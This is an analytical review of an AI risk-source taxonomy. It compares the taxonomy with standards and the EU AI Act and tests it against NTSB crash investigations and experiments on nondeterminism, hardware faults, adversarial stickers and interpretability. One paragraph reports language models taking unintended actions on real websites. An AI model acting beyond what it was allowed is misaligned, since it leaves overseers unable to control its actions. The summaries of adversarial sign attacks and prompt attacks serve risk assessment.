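The main disagreement concerns fairness, privacy and security, which ISO/IEC 23894 (*Information technology*, 2023) lists as objectives and Steimers and Schneider list as sources of risk. It arises partly because "risk" has two meanings. ISO/IEC 23894 follows ISO 31000 and defines risk in terms of objectives, so an organisation has to decide what it wants to protect before it can look for threats. Steimers and Schneider start from harm, as Guide 51 does, and look for whatever could cause it. A note in ISO/IEC 23894 warns that the competing definitions often cause confusion.

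Steimers and Schneider's definition fits awkwardly with their list of risk sources. Functional safety engineers understand harm as physical injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment, wording that the final draft of TR 5469 takes from IEC 61508. A job applicant rejected by a biased program has suffered none of these. TR 5469 applies this narrow meaning and has no heading for fairness or privacy. Steimers and Schneider include both because they also want to cover everything that affects a system's trustworthiness.

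Steimers and Schneider's own reasoning also counts against treating fairness as a source of risk. They exclude safety because it results from other properties, and they reject "incomplete specification", which other researchers list, because they see it as a consequence of complexity. Fairness should be excluded for the same reason, since they trace unfair results to unbalanced data, prejudiced labels and badly chosen objective functions. Privacy has a similar problem, because a leak of personal data results from collecting too much of it or from a model that reveals what it learned in training.

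Security differs from fairness and privacy because a model's weakness against slightly altered pictures is a property of the model and can lead directly to an injury. TR 5469 keeps it for that reason, under a more exact name. ISO/IEC 23894 is not strict about the division either, since it puts transparency and explainability on both lists. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 gives data poisoning as an example of a risk source related to machine learning. On balance, the ISO/IEC 23894 classification works better for fairness and privacy, and the paper's works better for security if "security" means a weakness to look for.

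Using both lists together has little drawback. For each source, an assessor can ask which objectives it threatens, since one fault can threaten several. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that standard object detection models recognise light-skinned pedestrians significantly better than dark-skinned ones. The cause may be how developers collected or prepared the training data, or the measure of success they chose for the model. The disparity is both unfair and dangerous, and an assessor who records it only as an ethical problem may never report it to the person responsible for the vehicle's safety.

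### Later catalogues of AI risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of published risk frameworks, presented Steimers and Schneider's taxonomy as its fourteenth framework in March 2025. The repository codes individual risks by whether a person or an AI causes them, whether the cause is intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment. These categories suit events such as a data leak better than properties such as "technological maturity", which has no cause or time of occurrence. Inclusion makes the taxonomy easier to find and compare with others, but the repository summarizes it without testing it.

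The 2023 framework by Schnitzer and colleagues covers similar ground and adds what the eight sources lack, namely when a problem arises and who should deal with it. Its authors, from Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, use the term "AI hazard" for any root cause that keeps a system from doing what its makers intended. They classify each hazard in three ways:

- **Life-cycle stage:** scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance. Biased data can enter during collection, while drift appears in operation.
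- **Mode:** technical, socio-technical or procedural. Overfitting, where a model adapts too closely to its training examples, is technical, and developers can measure it. Discrimination is socio-technical, because someone has to judge which differences are acceptable. A developer's poor choice of model is procedural, and one remedy is to make the developer justify the choice in writing.
- **Level:** the AI software alone, or the whole application with its hardware and surroundings. The developer can handle the first, but the second also needs experts in the field of use.

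The procedural hazards matter most for a comparison with Steimers and Schneider's 2022 list, which has no entry for bad decisions during development. The hazard list is itself described as an initial version, compiled for one industrial use case in power grids and covering mainly deep neural networks.

A later derivation is much more transparent. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) inferred risks from the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. They split Articles 8 to 15 into 111 candidate requirements and removed those that placed no duty on companies, leaving 87. Four raters independently sorted the 87 requirements. Only 27 addressed a risk specific to AI, while 40 concerned procedures and 20 documents. The raters also wrote short labels for the risks they identified, and two researchers merged 107 such labels into 40 sources of risk.

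Schnitzer and colleagues leave a comparison with existing taxonomies to future work, but their 40 entries can be roughly compared with the eight sources. Thirteen concern the collection, labelling and quality of data, which again suggests that data deserves its own heading. Eight concern human oversight and are more specific than Steimers and Schneider's "degree of automation and control". They include automation bias (people's tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), overseers without the necessary skill, and the lack of a way to stop the system. Privacy, bias, transparency, hardware and attacks also have entries. No entry covers technological maturity or the complexity of the environment, though "lack of robustness" comes close.

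The authors note that the Act does not explicitly address distribution shift, which Steimers and Schneider call drift and include in their older, shorter list. The overlap elsewhere is not independent support for their list, because the documents they had checked through Mock and colleagues included a draft of the Act.

The 2026 study also shows how much judgement such lists involve, even with written rules. The raters agreed least on which requirements concern AI-specific risks, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.61, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. This only just reached the threshold that Schnitzer and colleagues had set in advance, and all four raters worked at the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues report these details, so readers can see where the list is less reliable. Steimers and Schneider may have faced just as many doubtful cases, but they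 did not record them.

All these lists will need additions for newer kinds of AI. A proposal for a further standard, available from the Bureau of Indian Standards, criticises ISO/IEC 23894 for having no objectives for generative AI and warns that prompt attacks give attackers more ways in. The 2022 paper has the same gap. Under security, it covers altered inputs in general, but its examples are pictures and stickers, not instructions hidden in text that a language model reads. Steimers and Schneider wrote that the taxonomy could not be considered permanently complete and that new accidents or methods might reveal further sources of risk.

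### Standards and law since 2022

In 2022, Steimers and Schneider noted a gap between functional safety rules and AI. TR 5469 has since partly filled it with a scheme based on two questions.

One criterion is how the AI affects safety. At usage level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety-related system. At A2, it is used there without making such decisions, for example in diagnosis. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI that engineers use only while developing the system. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly. At level D, engineers have separated the AI from the safety function thoroughly enough to prevent any effect.

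Technology is also classed by whether engineers know how to make it safe enough. They can develop Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as further testing, and no adequate methods were known for Class III at the time of publication. A neural network that recognises a hand and stops a saw would be at level A1 and at best in Class II. If it only counted finished planks on a separate computer, it would be at level D, where existing standards suffice whatever the class.

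TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and sets no binding requirements. Its final draft, from 2023, noted that mature functional safety standards still did not deal with AI and that some prohibited it. It named one standard with relevant content, ISO 21448, which covers road vehicle hazards caused by the limits of a function rather than a fault. The planned successor to TR 5469, TS 22440, was still in committee in October 2025. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) records that ISO/IEC 23894 has become a European standard without changes, but Steimers and Schneider had already judged its draft unsuitable for safety-related systems.

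The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces the Machinery Directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, so their manufacturers can no longer certify them alone.

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Article 9 obliges providers of high-risk systems to identify the known and foreseeable risks. Schnitzer and colleagues found that all 18 of the article's requirements concern procedure and none specifies a risk particular to AI, so providers have to find a list of such risks elsewhere. The harmonised standards meant to supply the technical detail were unfinished in May 2026.

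The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, that would postpone both dates, so manufacturers need to check the amended text before relying on either.

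## Evidence from accidents and experiments

After the document check, Steimers and Schneider tested their list against fatal accidents, which led them to add hardware to it. They reasoned that an assessor who had worked through every source on the list should have found the technical deficiencies that investigators later identified. The paper does not show which source matched which deficiency. The accident reports it cites for this test are press articles about crashes in Texas, Arizona and Florida, two from the *New York Times* and one from Electrek, a news site about electric cars. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined all three crashes, and its findings undermine the paper's use of two of them.

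### Spring, Texas, 2021

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left a residential street in Spring, Texas, hit a tree and burned. Both men in it died. Two days later, Fortune's *In fatal Tesla crash, ‘no one’ was driving, investigators say* (2021) reported that, according to the authorities, the driver's seat had been empty, but that it was unclear whether the car's driver-assistance system was on. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, the men had been talking about Autopilot, Tesla's name for that system, shortly before they set off. Steimers and Schneider list the crash in their introduction among fatal accidents due to AI-related failures, citing an article headlined "2 Killed in Driverless Tesla Car Crash, Officials Say".

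On 10 May, the NTSB (2021) reported that Autopilot needs both its cruise control and its steering function, and that the steering function was not available on that part of the road. Home security footage also showed the owner getting into the driver's seat. On 21 October, the NTSB (2021) reported in a further update that both front seats were occupied at the time of the crash. Both updates were preliminary, but together they contradicted the two beliefs that had made the crash look like a failure of AI. Steimers and Schneider submitted their paper on 19 January 2022, three months after the second update.

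The NTSB's final report, *Electric Vehicle Run-off-Road Crash and Postcrash Fire*, came out in February 2023 and gives the probable cause as excessive speed and loss of control by a driver impaired by alcohol and two sedating antihistamines. The car reached 67 mph. Krisher (2023), in *Deadly Texas Tesla crash mystery solved*, reports that the driver's blood alcohol level was almost twice the Texas limit and that he had apparently moved to the back seat after the impact. Electrek's *Tesla is cleared in highly publicized fatal crash* quotes the reasoning for ruling out the one remaining possibility, that cruise control alone was on. Cruise control could not exceed about 30 mph on that road, and it accelerated more gently than the car's recorder showed. No AI was driving, so this crash cannot test a list of AI risks.

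### Tempe, Arizona, 2018

The Tempe crash is a much better test. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The system had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened in between from the data of the car's radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light:

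| Seconds before impact | Classification and response |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects her; the system classes her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, assumed to be standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle, assumed to be standing still |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, assumed to be standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle travelling along the next lane |
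| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the car's path; the system registers an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; an alarm sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the wheel at 39 mph |

Two design decisions explain most of this sequence. The system made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, so it never classified her as a pedestrian. It also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so each time it reclassified her, it lost the information it needed to predict her path.

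The lost seconds mattered because Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its build-up to 5 metres per second cubed, so full braking took 1.4 seconds to develop. Under those limits, a car at 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, including 25 while the braking builds up. At its original speed, it covers that distance in about 2.1 seconds. The system registered the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop. It could still have reduced the speed of the impact, but Uber had programmed it not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

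Uber relied on the operator for that, which made her the critic in Steimers and Schneider's sense. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The phone's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before impact, for about five seconds. The NTSB found that she had a clear line of sight to the pedestrian and would likely have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe if she had been attentive.

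The car also had Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled them whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed ideal sensors, so the braking may have avoided fewer collisions in practice. Even so, the result is good evidence for the paper's advice to add a second, independent safety device.

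An assessor considering the complexity of the environment would also have asked about pedestrians who cross in the middle of a block. Uber's operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely. But judging technological maturity by counting operating experience and incidents, as the paper suggests, might have falsely reassured the assessor. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. In the roughly 18 months before the crash, they had been involved in 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit the test car.

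A technical list also misses much of what the NTSB considered important. The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and traced the contributing factors at Uber to an inadequate safety culture. The division that developed the car had no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two operators to one, which allowed it to run more cars. In the months just before and after that change, its occasional video checks caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed recordings of this operator before the crash. The eight sources would prompt an assessor to ask whether a critic exists and how fast it can react, but not whether the company checks that the critic is watching.

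### Williston, Florida, 2016

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove at 74 mph under the trailer of a truck that was turning across its path, and the driver of the car died. In discussing system hardware, their eighth source of risk, Steimers and Schneider cite an article about the crash for their statement that hardware weaknesses had caused some accidents.

That article, from Electrek, appeared soon after the crash became public and gives two explanations. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer against a bright sky. Elon Musk, its chief executive, added that the radar ignores anything resembling an overhead road sign, to prevent false braking. The article also quotes an old online comment in which the driver mentioned "the blind spots of the current hardware". This may be why the crash came to look like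 a hardware problem, but a radar that filters out signs is working as its designers intended. A camera that cannot distinguish white from bright sky arguably has a hardware weakness in a loose sense, but the paper's chapter on hardware deals mainly with faults that develop in memory, processors and networks.

The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no mechanical failure. It concluded that Tesla had not designed the system to identify a truck crossing the car's path. The emergency braking was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and it responded to objects it could not classify only if both the camera and radar detected them. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, similarly found no defect, and none of the manufacturers it surveyed said that their emergency braking up to the 2016 model year was meant for crossing traffic. ISO 21448,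 the road vehicle standard mentioned earlier, covers this kind of hazard.

According to the NTSB, the probable cause of the crash was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention from relying too much on the automation. The drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. The agency also blamed Autopilot's design for letting the car driver disengage for long periods. During the 37 minutes that Autopilot was active, it detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven visual warnings, and each time he touched the wheel, the warning sequence could start again. The manual restricted automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the software let him use it on a road with crossing traffic.

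"Degree of automation and control" and "complexity of the environment" both cover this crash well, but "hardware", as the paper describes it, does not. Steimers and Schneider therefore had a poor reason for adding hardware, although it is a reasonable source of risk to include. Justifying it requires evidence about actual hardware faults.

The crashes are a weak test of the list because Spring has to be excluded and the other two mainly support the same two sources. Fairness, privacy and security played no part in any of them. Transparency came up only afterwards, when the NTSB complained that investigators could not read Tesla's data without Tesla's help. The categories are also so broad that someone who already knows the outcome can fit most accidents into at least one. In a stricter test, assessors would use the design documents of several systems, some of which later caused accidents,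 to predict the failures without knowing the outcomes.

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, reported that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. Of the taxonomy's sources of risk, degree of automation and control is the most likely to have helped an assessor anticipate this, since assessing it involves asking who approves each action and who can intervene. The paper's warning about unsafe exploration is also relevant, because the websites were real. An assessor could have used either to reach the right question, but not to identify which websites or actions to worry about.

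### From a test result to an accident rate

Experiments can check some of the paper's technical claims more directly than crashes can. They measure only part of what an insurer needs, however. Suppose a dangerous condition arises $f$ times per hour of operation, leads to a wrong output with probability $p$, and the wrong output injures someone with probability $q$. The accident rate from that cause is then

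$$\lambda = f\,p\,q.$$

A laboratory test estimates $p$, usually for a condition that the researchers created on purpose. It provides almost no information about $f$, such as how often vandals put stickers on signs, and little about $q$, which depends on speed, bystanders and whether anyone steps in.

Operating data can supply the whole product, but only if there is a lot of it. After the Williston crash, Electrek repeated Tesla's comparison of one death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot with one per 94 million miles in the US generally, and concluded that Autopilot was statistically safer. One death is far too few to support that conclusion. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for the Autopilot rate runs from about one per 23 million miles to one per 5 billion, and the US average lies well inside it. The roads and cars in the two groups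 also differed. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers report crashes and the miles driven with automation switched on, because nobody can calculate a meaningful rate without those figures.

### Determinism

Steimers and Schneider write that AI systems are completely deterministic, except when they learn continuously. Besides their argument about free will, they use this claim to attribute apparently random behaviour to a complex environment. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, tested the equivalent assumption for language models in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Its researchers sent the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman to a large open model 1,000 times. They set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero. At that setting, the model should always pick the most likely next word and produce the same text each time.

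The model produced 80 different texts across 1,000 outputs, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). At the 103rd token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds back to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. If the computer adds the two fours first, it gets 1008, which rounds to 1010. A server groups requests from different users, and the size of the group affects the order of the additions. A tiny difference can then change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the texts diverge from there. When the researchers rewrote the calculations so that group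 size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the time rose from 26 seconds to 42.

The paper's claim thus holds for the mathematics of a trained model but not for many systems in use. The variation in their results does not support arguments for machine free will, since rounding errors are no more free than fixed rules. It does matter for safety testing, because an assessor who sees a system pass a test once cannot assume that the same input will pass again. A model that runs alone on a robot's controller, with a fixed order of calculation, avoids this particular problem.

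### Hardware faults

Evidence supports both the paper's warning that AI's heavy computation makes hardware faults more dangerous and its remark that models tolerate some of these faults.

Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019), in *Terminal Brain Damage*, flipped single bits in the stored parameters of 19 image classifiers. Most of the models had at least one parameter where flipping a particular bit cut accuracy by more than 90%. The researchers estimated that in large models, 40 to 50% of parameters could each reduce accuracy by more than 10% if a single bit were flipped.

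The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the last bit of the number 0.5 changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. If each vulnerable parameter has only one dangerous bit, a random flip causes serious damage about once in 70 cases. Redundancy therefore copes with most random faults, but this average gives little assurance for a function that has to meet a safety integrity level.

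Faults during training are harder to notice. Silent data corruption occurs when a processor calculates wrongly without reporting an error. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on up to 16,384 graphics processors, and attributed six of them to silent data corruption, a count that excludes any cases that went undetected.

Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, studied the effects of silent data corruption on faulty machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn from service. They ran the same training steps on healthy and faulty machines and compared the results. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but over a longer period the models drifted to different parameters, and on some machines the training error suddenly jumped. This supports Steimers and Schneider's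 advice to examine the training computer as well as the one in the product. It is also a better reason than the Williston crash for including hardware as a source of risk.

### Stickers on traffic signs

Steimers and Schneider cite a 2018 experiment in which Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The stickers caused their classifier to classify it as a different sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. But the classifier was a research model, and the researchers counted each frame separately.

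In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested such attacks on cars that people can buy. Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of a particular car, but most did not work on other cars, and overall success was much lower than the earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly remember a sign at least until the car has passed it.

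An attack that hides a sign in most frames can still fail if the car remembers earlier detections. Suppose the attack hides the sign in 84.8% of frames, the frames are independent, and the car needs to detect the sign only once in 20 frames. The attack then succeeds with probability $0.848^{20}$, or about 4%. The true probability would be higher because real frames resemble each other, but the attack would still have to hide the sign throughout the car's approach. Memory also makes it easier to trick the car into seeing a sign that is not there, because one false detection may be enough.

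Security therefore belongs on the list of risk sources, but the 84.8% figure greatly overstates the danger to a typical car on the road. An assessor should test the complete product, including its memory and any map data, and test for invented signs separately from hidden ones.

### Explainability and accuracy

Steimers and Schneider warn that explainable models often make poorer decisions. Rudin had already disputed this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argued that when data consist of meaningful features, such as age or temperature, simple and complex models often perform about equally well once developers have prepared the data properly. A readable model can even be more accurate, because people can spot and correct its mistakes.

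Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can draw on more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. She compares it with a short set of rules that uses only age, sex and number of earlier offences and predicts new arrests about as accurately.

A larger comparison supports the same conclusion. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven readable models with seven common machine learning models on 20 data sets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. The readable models were generalised additive models, which calculate a separate curve for each feature and add the results. If such a model predicts machine failures from temperature and vibration, an engineer can look at the temperature curve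 alone and see where the risk starts to rise.

All 20 data sets were tables, however, and a protective device with a camera works on pixels, which mean nothing individually. Rudin describes an image classifier that shows similar parts of training pictures to explain its answer, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. This is encouraging, but people can follow the comparisons without being able to check how the classifier calculates similarity. A developer who chooses a black box for sensor readings in a table should have to show that a readable model performed worse on the same data. The paper's warning is still a sensible starting assumption for cameras.
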